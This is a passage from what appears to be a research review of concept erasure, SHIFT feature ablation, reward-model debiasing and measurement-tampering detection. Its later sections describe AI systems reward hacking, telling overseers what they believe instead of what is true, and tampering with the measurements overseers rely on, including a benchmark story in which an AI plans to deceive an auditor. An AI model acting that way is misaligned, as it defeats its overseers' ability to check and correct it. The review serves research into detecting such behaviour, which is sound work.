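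In the same example, INLP removes x₁ along with z. The probe for z has weights (−1, 1), and INLP deletes that direction instead of c. The remaining component is proportional to x₁ + x₂ = 2x₁ + z, which still contains z, so a second round deletes it too, and no information about x₁ is left.

LEACE's formula also covers a form of *activation steering*, a popular way of controlling language models. Researchers take the average activation with a concept present, subtract the average with it absent, and add multiples of the resulting vector while the model runs. To suppress the concept, they instead remove each activation's component along that vector. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that this removal is LEACE when the activations have zero mean and are already white, provided the vector is scaled to length 1. Whitening then changes nothing, and c points along the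 difference of means, so only the projection step is left. Real activations are not white. Removing the component still makes the group means equal, so it achieves linear guardedness, but it changes the activations more than necessary. Any limit on what linear guardedness achieves therefore also applies to this kind of steering.

### What happens to the intended signal

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ = y + noise and x₂ = z + noise, where y is the intended signal and z is the spurious one. In the biographies, y would be profession and z would be gender. Both y and z are 1 or −1 with equal probability, and their correlation is ρ. The noise terms are independent and have equal variance.

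The covariance of (x₁, x₂) with z is (ρ, 1), because x₁ covaries with z whenever y does. LEACE collapses that direction. The only information that survives is the combination of x₁ and x₂ that has no covariance with z, namely x₁ − ρx₂. Its covariance with the intended signal is

Cov(x₁ − ρx₂, y) = 1 − ρ × ρ = 1 − ρ²

The noise does not shrink with the signal, so the usable information can fall faster than the covariance. The last column below gives the correlation between the surviving combination and y when each noise term has variance 0.25.

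| Correlation ρ between y and z | Surviving covariance with y | Surviving correlation with y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At ρ = 1 the data are fully ambiguous. LEACE leaves only x₁ − x₂, the difference between two noise terms, so it erases profession along with gender.

LEACE works much better when one fits it on data where y and z are uncorrelated. The covariance with z is then (0, 1), so the edit leaves x₁ unchanged. One can then apply the same edit to the ambiguous training set and train a classifier on the result. The fitting data need labels for z but not for y. This requirement is weaker than the one for disambiguating data, which need labels for the intended signal. For the professor–nurse classifier, texts labeled by gender but not by profession would be enough, as long as they included male nurses and female professors.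 But someone has to know that gender is the problem before collecting the labels.

### Gender in BERT's biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the full Bias in Bios dataset, whose 28 professions are skewed by gender but include both genders. They erased gender from BERT's last-layer summary of each biography. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. RLACE came close with a similarly small edit, while INLP did not, and LEACE ran about a hundred times faster.

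They then tested how well a linear classifier could predict professions. They measured bias as the gap in true-positive rates between women and men. For nurses, for example, this is how much more often the classifier correctly labels female nurses than male nurses. They combined the gaps for all professions into one root-mean-square figure.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
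|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Erased activations | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Erased activations, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Belrose and colleagues describe the middle row inconsistently. They say that they fitted this classifier on the erased activations, but then report that refitting it on the same activations gave a different result. They most likely trained it on the original activations and applied it unchanged to the erased ones. If so, erasure more than halved the gap in an existing classifier and lowered its accuracy by two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392.

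Refitting raised accuracy by 0.8 points but undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap. LEACE had removed every linear trace of gender across the fitting data as a whole, so the new classifier could not have gained from one. But guardedness concerns the average man and the average woman over all professions together, so the proof does not limit the gap, which compares men and women within one profession.

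### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing a concept from one layer of a deep network may not be enough, since other layers may still carry it. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer. They fit the erasers in order, each on activations produced with the earlier erasers already applied. Erasers all fitted on the unedited model could fail, because editing an early layer changes the activations in later ones. INLP is unsuitable for scrubbing because the damage it does to the activations accumulates across layers until the model produces gibberish.

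They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, fitting the erasers on about 4 million tokens and testing on about 4 million more. As one control, they deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. As another, they used *spectral attribute removal* (SAL), an older method that also achieves linear guardedness but uses a perpendicular projection without whitening. The table gives the loss on predicting text, in bits per byte, for four of the models. The last row gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

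| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random deletion | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

LEACE had a large effect, while random deletion had almost none. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They attribute SAL's larger effect to damage beyond removing this information, and note that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the models rely on it.

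LEACE may still overestimate how much a model relies on grammatical categories. In three of the four Pythia models, scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss above that of a predictor that ignores context. A model that lacked only grammatical categories should do better than that, so the edits probably broke something else. The random control is also weak because it matches the number of dimensions erased but not how much the model uses them. In some models, LEACE's oblique projections made activations grow from layer to layer until the numbers overflowed, so Belrose and colleagues blended in some of SAL's projection wherever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance.

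Part of speech is a very broad concept, involved in almost every word a model predicts. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks on whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. A proxy goal would be one such concept.

### Protecting the task

LEACE keeps the overall change to the activation small, but it doesn't account for which parts of the activation the task needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE (called SPLICE in an early version), which also reduces the activation's covariance with the concept z to zero but keeps its covariance with the task label y exactly the same. SPLINCE picks the smallest edit that meets both conditions.

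In the two-coordinate example, SPLINCE addresses the 1 − ρ² problem mostly by rescaling what LEACE leaves. It has to collapse the same direction as LEACE, so again only x₁ − ρx₂ survives. To restore the original covariance with y, it multiplies that combination by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 at ρ = 0.9. The noise grows by the same factor, so the correlation with y stays at 0.24. At ρ = 1 the two conditions contradict each other and no solution exists. Holstege and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the task and concept covariances do not overlap.

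They also prove that, in general, if two projections collapse the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one. SPLINCE can therefore help only when the classifier is not refitted, or is refitted with a penalty on large weights. With such a penalty, the scale of the signal matters because a weak signal needs large weights. They tested the penalised case by training classifiers to identify professors in Bias in Bios, varying how strongly profession correlated with gender. As the correlation rose, SPLINCE beat LEACE and SAL on both average and worst-group accuracy.

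The other case is language models, whose final layer takes too much compute to refit. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes (plumbers are men) while keeping factual gender (a waitress is a woman). They measured the factor by which a one-unit rise in the stereotype or factual score multiplied a model's odds of continuing with "he" rather than "she". A factor of 1 means no influence. In Llama 2 7B, LEACE cut the stereotype factor from 3.59 to 0.85 and SPLINCE cut it to 0.79. The factual factor fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, the factual factor fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE did in every model, but preserving a covariance did not keep the models' behaviour unchanged. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle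 layers and that they have no theory of when it should beat LEACE.

Another approach is to separate the two concepts before erasing one. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure how much harder one concept becomes to predict after LEACE has erased another. They then train a transformation of the activations that reduces this interference, and apply an existing eraser to the result. They report that this raised worst-group accuracy by 21.89 points on average, with little change in how much of the unwanted concept remained after erasure. Their method also needs labels for the concepts it separates.

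### Leakage within task classes

When y and z are correlated, linear guardedness has a side effect that the two-coordinate example makes visible. At ρ = 0.9, the surviving combination x₁ − 0.9x₂ has these averages:

| | z = 1 | z = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| y = −1 | −1.9 | −0.1 |

Of the examples with z = 1, 95% also have y = 1, so their average is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × (−1.9) = 0. The examples with z = −1 also average zero, so z is linearly guarded. But within either row, where y is known, the remaining number still predicts z well. Erasure has also reversed the bias. The common cases (y and z equal) used to be the easy ones, but now they are only 0.2 apart and hard to tell from each other, while the rare cases are 3.8 apart.

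He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose the average of a linear score depends only on the task label and is higher by d when y = 1. If y = 1 for 88% of one concept group and 11% of the other, the groups' average scores differ by 0.77d. Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so d must be zero, which makes the score useless for the task. The average of any linear score that stays useful must therefore differ by concept within at least one task class. The proof does not depend on which eraser produced the activations, so it also applies to SPLINCE.

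Those percentages come from their main experiment, which used 19,237 chest X-rays. Some show a collapsed lung, the condition to be detected, and some show a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. Classifiers for collapsed lungs are known to use the tube as a shortcut. He and colleagues approached this as a privacy problem, in which a hospital wants to share image activations without revealing who has had treatment, but the data have the same structure as the professor–nurse problem. They compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the means of the two concept groups within each task class rather than overall. Each figure is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The predictors of the tube were also given the diagnosis.

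| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Predicting the tube within a diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Predicting the tube within a diagnosis, best predictor | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear classifier much less accurate, and the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis. It also reversed the bias, as in the toy example. Before erasure, the linear classifier detected treated collapsed lungs better than untreated ones, by 0.063. After LEACE, it detected them worse, by 0.194. TC-LEACE avoided the reversal and most of the accuracy loss, with about the same leakage. When He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the gain was clear only for strongly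 correlated pairs and was not statistically significant over all pairs.

Equal means within each class is arguably the better target for correcting a spurious feature. In the toy example, TC-LEACE would collapse the direction (0, 1) at any correlation short of 1 and leave x₁ intact. But it needs labels for both signals, and it learns from the cases where they differ. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which He and colleagues think made estimates for this group unreliable. On fully ambiguous data, z does not vary within a class, so TC-LEACE would remove nothing, whereas LEACE would remove both signals.

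### Nonlinear predictors

A network can store a concept without making the group means differ. If a neuron is at 1 or −1 equally often when a concept is present and at 0 when it is absent, both means are zero, but squaring the activation reveals the concept. In the experiment with faces, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data that He and colleagues used to fit LEACE, as the proof requires. On new people it scored 0.54 to 0.55, because means estimated from a sample are never exactly right. A small neural network, which can also use nonlinear information, scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the same erased activations.

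This hidden information may do little harm if only a linear classifier on the last layer reads the activations, as in the BERT experiment. But if the eraser is in the middle of a network, the layers after it are nonlinear and could in principle use whatever remains. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether training with an eraser in place would lead the network to encode the concept nonlinearly instead. They also doubt that a general solution exists, because a network could in theory encrypt a concept within its activations, and removing it without other damage should be at least as hard as decoding it.

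Researchers have also tried to erase concepts so that nonlinear probes can't recover them, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the problem as largely open. One older approach maps activations into a richer space and erases the concept linearly there, which protects only against probes that are linear in that space. Another trains a network to hide the concept from an adversary, but a new adversary can often recover it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several such methods on BERT against a range of nonlinear probes. On each dataset, even after the best method was applied, a probe could still predict the concept with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

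Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, uses a statistic that is zero only when two variables are independent, with no linear or nonlinear relationship. It trains a series of small networks, each of which lowers this statistic between the activations and the concept while keeping the activations informative about the task. In their tests, this reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to about chance. The loss of task accuracy depended on both the model and the data. On biographies represented by DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, and with profession labels to guide the process, Obliviator erased gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. The loss was greater with BERT, so part of it comes from how a particular model mixes the two signals. When the researchers made one dataset more skewed, so that the task label increasingly predicted the concept, each step of erasure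 reduced task accuracy more.

Erasing a concept well enough to defeat the probes someone has tried doesn't prove that other probes will fail. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against nonlinear probes from two conditions: the edited activations are independent of the concept, and a decoder given both those activations and the concept's value can reconstruct the original activations. A trained network will meet these conditions only approximately.

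Even if the erased activation is fully independent of the concept z, it can still reveal z within a class of the task label y. Suppose y and z are independent coin flips, and the erased activation records only whether they match. As He and colleagues point out, that activation is independent of z, but anyone who knows y can work out z from it.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much information any eraser, linear or not, could keep while removing a concept completely. When the data are fully ambiguous, so that y equals z in every example, activations independent of z are by definition also independent of y, and a perfect eraser would remove all of the intended signal.

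## Has SHIFT passed harder tests, and do simpler remedies do as well?

On the fully ambiguous biographies, where LEACE would erase both signals, SHIFT roughly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. But gender is unusually easy to remove from a short biography, because a few words such as "she" and "his" reveal most of it. Anyone who knows that can delete those words without looking inside the network.

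### Deleting the words

*SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* (2025) makes this objection after rerunning the Pythia experiment. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated, 10 came from the SAE on the word embeddings. The embeddings do not yet combine information from different words, so these features can respond only to individual tokens. The figures are percentages on the balanced set.

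| Method | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 features (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Ablate only the 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Ablate only the other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Delete gendered words, train a probe on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

The 10 embedding features alone achieve most of SHIFT's improvement. The other 45 do nearly as well on average, but accuracy on the worst group is much lower. The last row uses no SAE and comes from removing pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies, then training an ordinary probe on the ambiguous set. The same method reached only 86.5% at layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had put their classifier, so the choice of layer matters. With a different language model, though, a probe on the word embeddings alone reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a language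 model.

Marks accepted the criticism. He replied that the experiment shows the method works as intended, though it does not beat simpler methods on this dataset. Ablation might have left enough gender information for the classifier to learn the same rule again, but it didn't.

He also warned that SHIFT may have succeeded here only because ablating those features amounts to deleting the words. If so, it would fail wherever word deletion fails, so he cautioned against defending SHIFT on the grounds that word deletion would obviously fail on other tasks while SHIFT has no reason to. He regards the results without embedding features as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

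Word deletion works only if someone already knows what the spurious signal is and can cut it out of the input. Marks pointed out that SHIFT, by contrast, could expose a correlation nobody had noticed, though the biographies experiment did not test this.

### An automatic version of the test

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human annotator. For each feature, it was given five passages that strongly activated the feature and five words that the feature promoted, and it rated how closely the feature was related to each concept on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the instructions where Claude's ratings differed from theirs. Agreement afterwards was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for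 perfect agreement) of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

The test begins with a linear classifier trained on ambiguous data. Because the classifier reads the SAE's output directly, no gradients are needed to rank the features. Each feature's score is

(v · w) × (ā₊ − ā₋)

where v is the feature's direction, w is the classifier's weight vector, and ā₊ and ā₋ are the feature's average activations on the two classes. A feature scores highly only if the classifier is sensitive to its direction and the feature is more active on one class than the other. The researchers ablate the top-ranked features that the judge considers unrelated to the task, then measure accuracy on a balanced set:

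S = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means ablation did as well as training on balanced data. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment without retraining would score 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

Karvonen and colleagues added a second pair of professions, architects and journalists, and a different kind of task based on Amazon reviews. The two signals in the review task are the type of product and whether the review is positive, so every book review might be positive and every CD review negative. This is a better test than the biographies because no short list of words carries all the sentiment in a review. The table gives their biography results as percentages on balanced data.

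| Model and professions | Gender accuracy, before → after | Profession accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | 77 → 52 | 72 → 91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | 86 → 53 | 63 → 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | 64 → 83 | 86 → 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | 69 → 94 | 80 → 55 |

In the Gemma rows, the researchers ablated the profession features instead, which turned the classifiers into better gender classifiers. They did this to get a large change, because Gemma's classifiers already relied mostly on profession. This is a fair test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but there was little spurious reliance on gender to correct. With large training batches, the Gemma classifier had barely learned gender at all. All eight "after" figures come from whichever SAE did best, so someone with only ambiguous data, who couldn't tell which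 SAE that was, should expect worse results.

SHIFT doesn't need an SAE on the embeddings to succeed on the original professor–nurse task. With 16 SAEs of the older design, including the one on the embeddings, it raised Pythia's accuracy from 59% to 88%. With a single SAE of a newer design, applied only to the layer-4 residual stream, it raised accuracy to 90%. Its success could still depend on individual words, since the residual stream at layer 4 may carry plenty of information about which words appeared.

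### What the benchmark scores mean

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made this test one of eight in *SAEBench*, a standard suite, and called it *spurious correlation removal*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and compared them mostly on Gemma-2-2B. This test's score combines eight tasks, four with pairs of professions and four with pairs of product types.

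They dropped the language-model judge and instead trained a probe to predict the spurious signal, then ablated the features that contributed most to it. This is quick, but the probe needs gender labels that don't coincide with profession. The score therefore measures how cleanly a dictionary separates two concepts that someone has already labeled. It doesn't test SHIFT's selling point, that a person with ambiguous data could pick the right features.

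With 20 features ablated, every newer design beat the original. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that broad concepts keep their own features, scored best. For most other designs, a larger dictionary gave a lower score. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so ablating a fixed number of them removes less of the concept.

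They also suspect *feature absorption*. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE can use one fewer active feature if its "pig" feature also carries the information about mammals and its "mammal" feature stays off for pigs. Ablating the "mammal" feature would then leave the mammal concept in place for pigs. Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the concepts poorly.

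*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the suite, which Chanin had helped to write, and recommends that nobody use this score to compare SAEs. He computed the score five times with different random seeds on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 features. It averaged 0.17 after ablating 10 features and 0.35 after ablating 500. The noise was moderate. With 500 features, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by almost 0.09 in single runs for the difference to be meaningful. The averages matter more for SHIFT, because ablating even 500 features, far more than an annotator would want to read, closed only about a third of the gap to the oracle.

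Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions to check how well an SAE had recovered them. A perfect dictionary, included for comparison, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs when 10 features were ablated. When 500 were ablated, the correlation between the score and a dictionary's true quality was −0.64. In real models, the score fell as the SAEs trained.

One likely reason is that a perfect dictionary stores the spurious concept in a single feature, so ablating ten features also removes nine that represent other things. In that case, the score would be a bad measure of dictionaries, but it wouldn't show that ablation fails to remove spurious signals. It does suggest that the number of features to delete should depend on the concept, and there is no direct way to check that number with ambiguous data.

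### Against probes and average differences

When researchers have labels for the concept, SAEs have done worse than simpler methods in several 2025 comparisons that Chanin cites. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations, even with scarce data, noisy labels or a shift between training and test data. Wu and colleagues found SAEs worse at steering language models than both prompting and the usual *difference-of-means* steering vectors. A Google DeepMind team reported similar results on a safety-related probing task.

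Two other findings he cites raise more doubts about SHIFT. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs with random features matched trained ones on several tests, including a test of editing a model's behaviour. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained the same SAE with different random seeds, and only about 30% of the features recurred, so an annotator's list of features to delete would depend partly on the seed.

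The comparisons that SAEs lost don't show whether simpler remedies do as well on ambiguous data, because SHIFT is meant to work without labels. Like LEACE, a difference of means would capture both profession and gender on the professor–nurse training set, so it needs other text labelled for gender. SHIFT has a clear advantage only if nobody has identified the spurious signal in advance, or if it is hard to find examples where that signal varies independently of the intended one.

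### Length and flattery in reward models

A *reward model* is a network trained on human comparisons to score a language model's responses, and those scores are used as the reward in further training. If raters tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model can learn to reward length and flattery. Reward models are therefore an obvious place to try feature removal on a problem that matters for safety. The 2025 critique of SHIFT recommended trying this and reported no known attempt to separate, for example, flattery from correctness. Several papers have since come close to doing so.

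*One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the difference-of-means method. It takes the reward model's last activation h, just before the final step that turns it into a score, and subtracts the part that lies along a bias direction p of length 1:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here α sets the strength of the removal. If the final step is linear, as it usually is, the score is w · h and the edit lowers it by α(p · h)(w · p). For example, with α = 1 and w · p = 0.5, a long answer with p · h = 4 drops from 5 to 3, while a short answer with p · h = 1 drops from 4 to 3.5. The short answer now scores higher, and no later layer can reverse this. But if the long answers used to calculate p were also better, p partly represents quality, and the edit penalises that too.

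Other work uses SAEs:

- *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) has people label reasoning steps as normal or as *reward hacking*, meaning that they exploit a flaw in the scoring. It then finds the SAE features that behave differently on the two kinds and cuts off their influence on the score.
- *IR³* (2026) first reconstructs a reward function, then uses an SAE to write each score as a sum of contributions from separate features, which a person can read like an itemised bill.
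- *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) traces unstable preferences to a recognisable pattern of SAE features and intervenes on it without retraining the model.
- *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features that differ between preferred and rejected responses, and uses them to clean (or deliberately corrupt) the training data instead of editing the network.

*IR³* is closest to SHIFT, because a person could find in its itemised score a feature that nobody had thought to look for. *Causal Reward Adjustment* relies on the kind of labels that SHIFT avoids. To test SHIFT directly, researchers would train a reward model only on comparisons in which the more correct answer is also the more flattering one. Annotators would then choose the features to ablate, and the researchers would test the ablated model on comparisons where correctness and flattery conflict.

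### Changing the objective

If the spurious signal is easy to measure, researchers can also train the reward model not to use it. Answer length is the easiest case because measuring it only requires counting words.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a second model to predict the reward from length alone. The reward model trains on the sum of two losses: the usual one for matching human preferences, and the absolute correlation between its scores and the length-based predictions. Training alternates between the two models so that the predictions stay current as the reward model changes. *CoLD* (2025) uses a similar method for models that score each step of a mathematical solution, combining an explicit penalty on length with a learned estimate of the remaining bias.

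*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead trains the reward model to separate what should determine the score from what should not. Its average scores for mathematical answers were nearly constant across length groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The comparison models' averages varied much more. They mostly gave longer answers lower scores, so correcting them on the assumption that reward models always favour length would have made the bias worse.

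These methods cannot resolve full ambiguity either. If the better answer were always the longer one, the two losses in *Bias Fitting* would conflict, and no setting of them would show whether people had cared about quality or length.

Marks's rule of thumb is that ordinary training will usually fix a problem better than interpretability will if the problem, such as flattery, is easy to provoke and detect in a model's behaviour. This implies that the critique's suggestion of using SHIFT to make reward models less sycophantic would probably work less well than ordinary training, at least where raters can recognise flattery. He expects interpretability to help when something prevents people from collecting or judging the relevant data, but even then he advises trying to get better data first.

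### Looking for the levels that tell goals apart

For agents, the equivalent of better data is more training on levels where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find such levels automatically using *regret*, the difference between the highest possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. If an agent always runs to the corner of a maze and reaching the cheese earns 1, its regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when the cheese is somewhere the agent never goes. If levels where the agent misses the cheese make up 1% of training, they barely affect the average reward, but an adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret would choose almost nothing else.

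*Minimax regret* training is meant to find the policy with the lowest regret under the worst such choice. In theory, this prevents goal misgeneralization. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal, with zero regret, in every level. A policy within ε of that ideal has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested approximations of this in three grid worlds. An agent trained in the ordinary way, on randomly drawn levels, needed conflicting levels to make up about 10% of training in two worlds and 1% in the third. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The most flexible method keeps a stock of high-regret levels and makes small edits to them. When given the exact regret, it succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero proportion they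 tried, down to one level in 100,000.

Calculating exact regret requires solving each level, which is rarely possible outside a toy world. The practical substitute compares the agent's current score with the best it has ever achieved in that level. In a world where the agent collects keys to open chests, the method did worse than ordinary training with this substitute. The agent seldom scored well by luck in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated what was possible there. If training contained no conflicting levels, the method succeeded only when its edits could create some.

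Unlike word deletion, minimax regret doesn't require anyone to name the proxy. But it assumes that the agent can train on levels where the goals conflict, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

### When removal would be the better tool

Marks gives the example of a pneumonia classifier whose positive X-rays all come from one hospital and whose negative ones all come from another. Collecting the missing combinations might mean moving sick patients between hospitals, and there is no word to delete or simulator to generate new cases. Removing the hospital information inside the network therefore looks attractive, but it may not require SHIFT. Someone could use X-rays taken at the two hospitals for unrelated reasons, label each with its hospital, and fit LEACE on those, provided that pneumonia was about equally common in both sets. SHIFT would be worth the extra work if nobody had suspected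 the hospital and an annotator reading through the features found one for a particular scanner's markings.

A harder case is a model that may have learned to report what its overseers believe instead of what is true. Researchers can collect questions on which the two might differ, but they can't tell which answer is right, so more data don't help. Minimax regret doesn't help either, because it calculates regret from the same overseers' rewards. Overseers can label what they believe for LEACE to erase, but their beliefs are mostly correct wherever anyone can check, so this would also erase much of the model's information about what is true.

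The remaining option is to choose features by what they appear to mean. This would work only if the network represented the overseers' beliefs separately from the facts, and still used the facts after the belief features were removed. An annotator would also have to be able to tell the two kinds of features apart.

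## Can anyone tell a proxy goal from the intended goal by looking at features?

The people who judged SHIFT's features for the biographies had an easy job because a feature that fires on "she" is plainly about gender, which shouldn't determine whether the model classifies someone as a nurse. Without labels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, the method depends entirely on judgements like this. Marks himself expects them to fail in a more important case, where a model may have learned to report what people believe instead of what is true.

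### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to reveal information it has when nobody can check its answers. In Marks's version, two classifiers label factual statements as true or false. Both use a language model assumed to be smarter than the smartest humans. The good classifier follows the language model's best guess about what is true, while the bad one predicts what smart humans would think. The two always agree on easy statements, which people can reliably check.

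If researchers applied SHIFT to the bad classifier using only easy statements, Marks expects that they would have little trouble finding the features that most affect its answers. This assumes that the SAEs capture all the important computation, which he grants for the sake of argument but considers unrealistic. He expects the judging step to fail completely, because an annotator might have to distinguish a feature that represents "true according to smart humans" from one that represents "true". Both features fire on exactly the same checkable statements, so judging the features would be as hard as judging the model's behaviour.

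Harder statements could make things worse. Suppose an annotator judges 100 of them and gets three wrong, the same three that most experts get wrong. A feature that tracked truth perfectly would match the annotator's answers on only 97 statements, while one that tracked expert belief would match on all 100. The annotator would probably label the belief feature "true", dismiss the truth feature as a noisier version of it, and ablate the truth feature by mistake.

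This objection reflects a more general doubt that features are easier to understand than the whole model. Annotators interpret an SAE feature from the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes, which is also how people study a whole model's behaviour. Marks finds this doubt reasonable but not conclusive, and he sees the biographies as evidence against it. Nobody could tell from the classifier's answers on ambiguous biographies whether it was using gender, but its features were trivial to interpret.

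A feature that seems easy to interpret can still mislead. SAEs with random features, which rival trained ones on several other tests, scored 0.87 for interpretability in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs.

### What a tampering model has to represent

Marks sees better prospects in *measurement tampering*, where a system manipulates the measurements its overseers rely on instead of achieving the outcome they want. In the vault example, a bad classifier predicts whether the cameras will show a diamond, and a good one predicts whether the diamond is there. The bad classifier's answer depends on the cameras for every input, even when nobody has touched them. A good classifier that reads a description of events in the vault need not consider the cameras at all, so camera features in its circuit would be suspicious. An annotator could recognise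 such features without knowing where the diamond is. (This wouldn't work for a classifier that sees only the footage, because even a good one would have to consider whether someone had tampered with the camera.)

Marks thinks solving measurement tampering would be almost as useful as solving ELK in general. Redwood Research's post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* offers a best guess that measurement tampering is the most important and tractable class of ELK problems. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that a system that chooses actions by their predicted results may corrupt the sensors if doing so is easier than achieving the goal.

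*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for studying the problem. In the simplest, each input is a short Python program. A vault starts with a diamond in it, a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three checks then measure the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector's code makes the vault always report a diamond's shine and print the word "Diamond". The robber's code removes the diamond and leaves only a rock of the same hardness, so all three checks still pass.

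Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where tampering may have occurred and the truth is unlabelled. This is the relaxed version of Marks's problem. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one when both pass every check. The ceiling is the score of a classifier trained on the true labels.

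| Dataset | What to judge | How a fake success arises | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Code leaves a lookalike or rewrites the checks | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | The AI plans to deceive an auditor | Probing methods beat the baselines but stayed far below a near-perfect ceiling |
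| Text properties | Did a text meet the last condition on a list? | Other conditions trigger similar edits | Some probing methods beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description requires? | A wrong program passes its tests | No method clearly beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the best methods came to the ceiling on the diamond data.

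One of these methods, *probing after concept erasure* (PACE), resembles LEACE. The researchers first train a language model to predict the checks. They then use the untrusted programs to find the direction in which the average activation when all checks pass differs from the average when at least one fails. They remove this direction from every activation and train a probe on the trusted programs. The probe can no longer rely on a linear signal for "the checks will pass", so it may learn "the diamond is there" instead.

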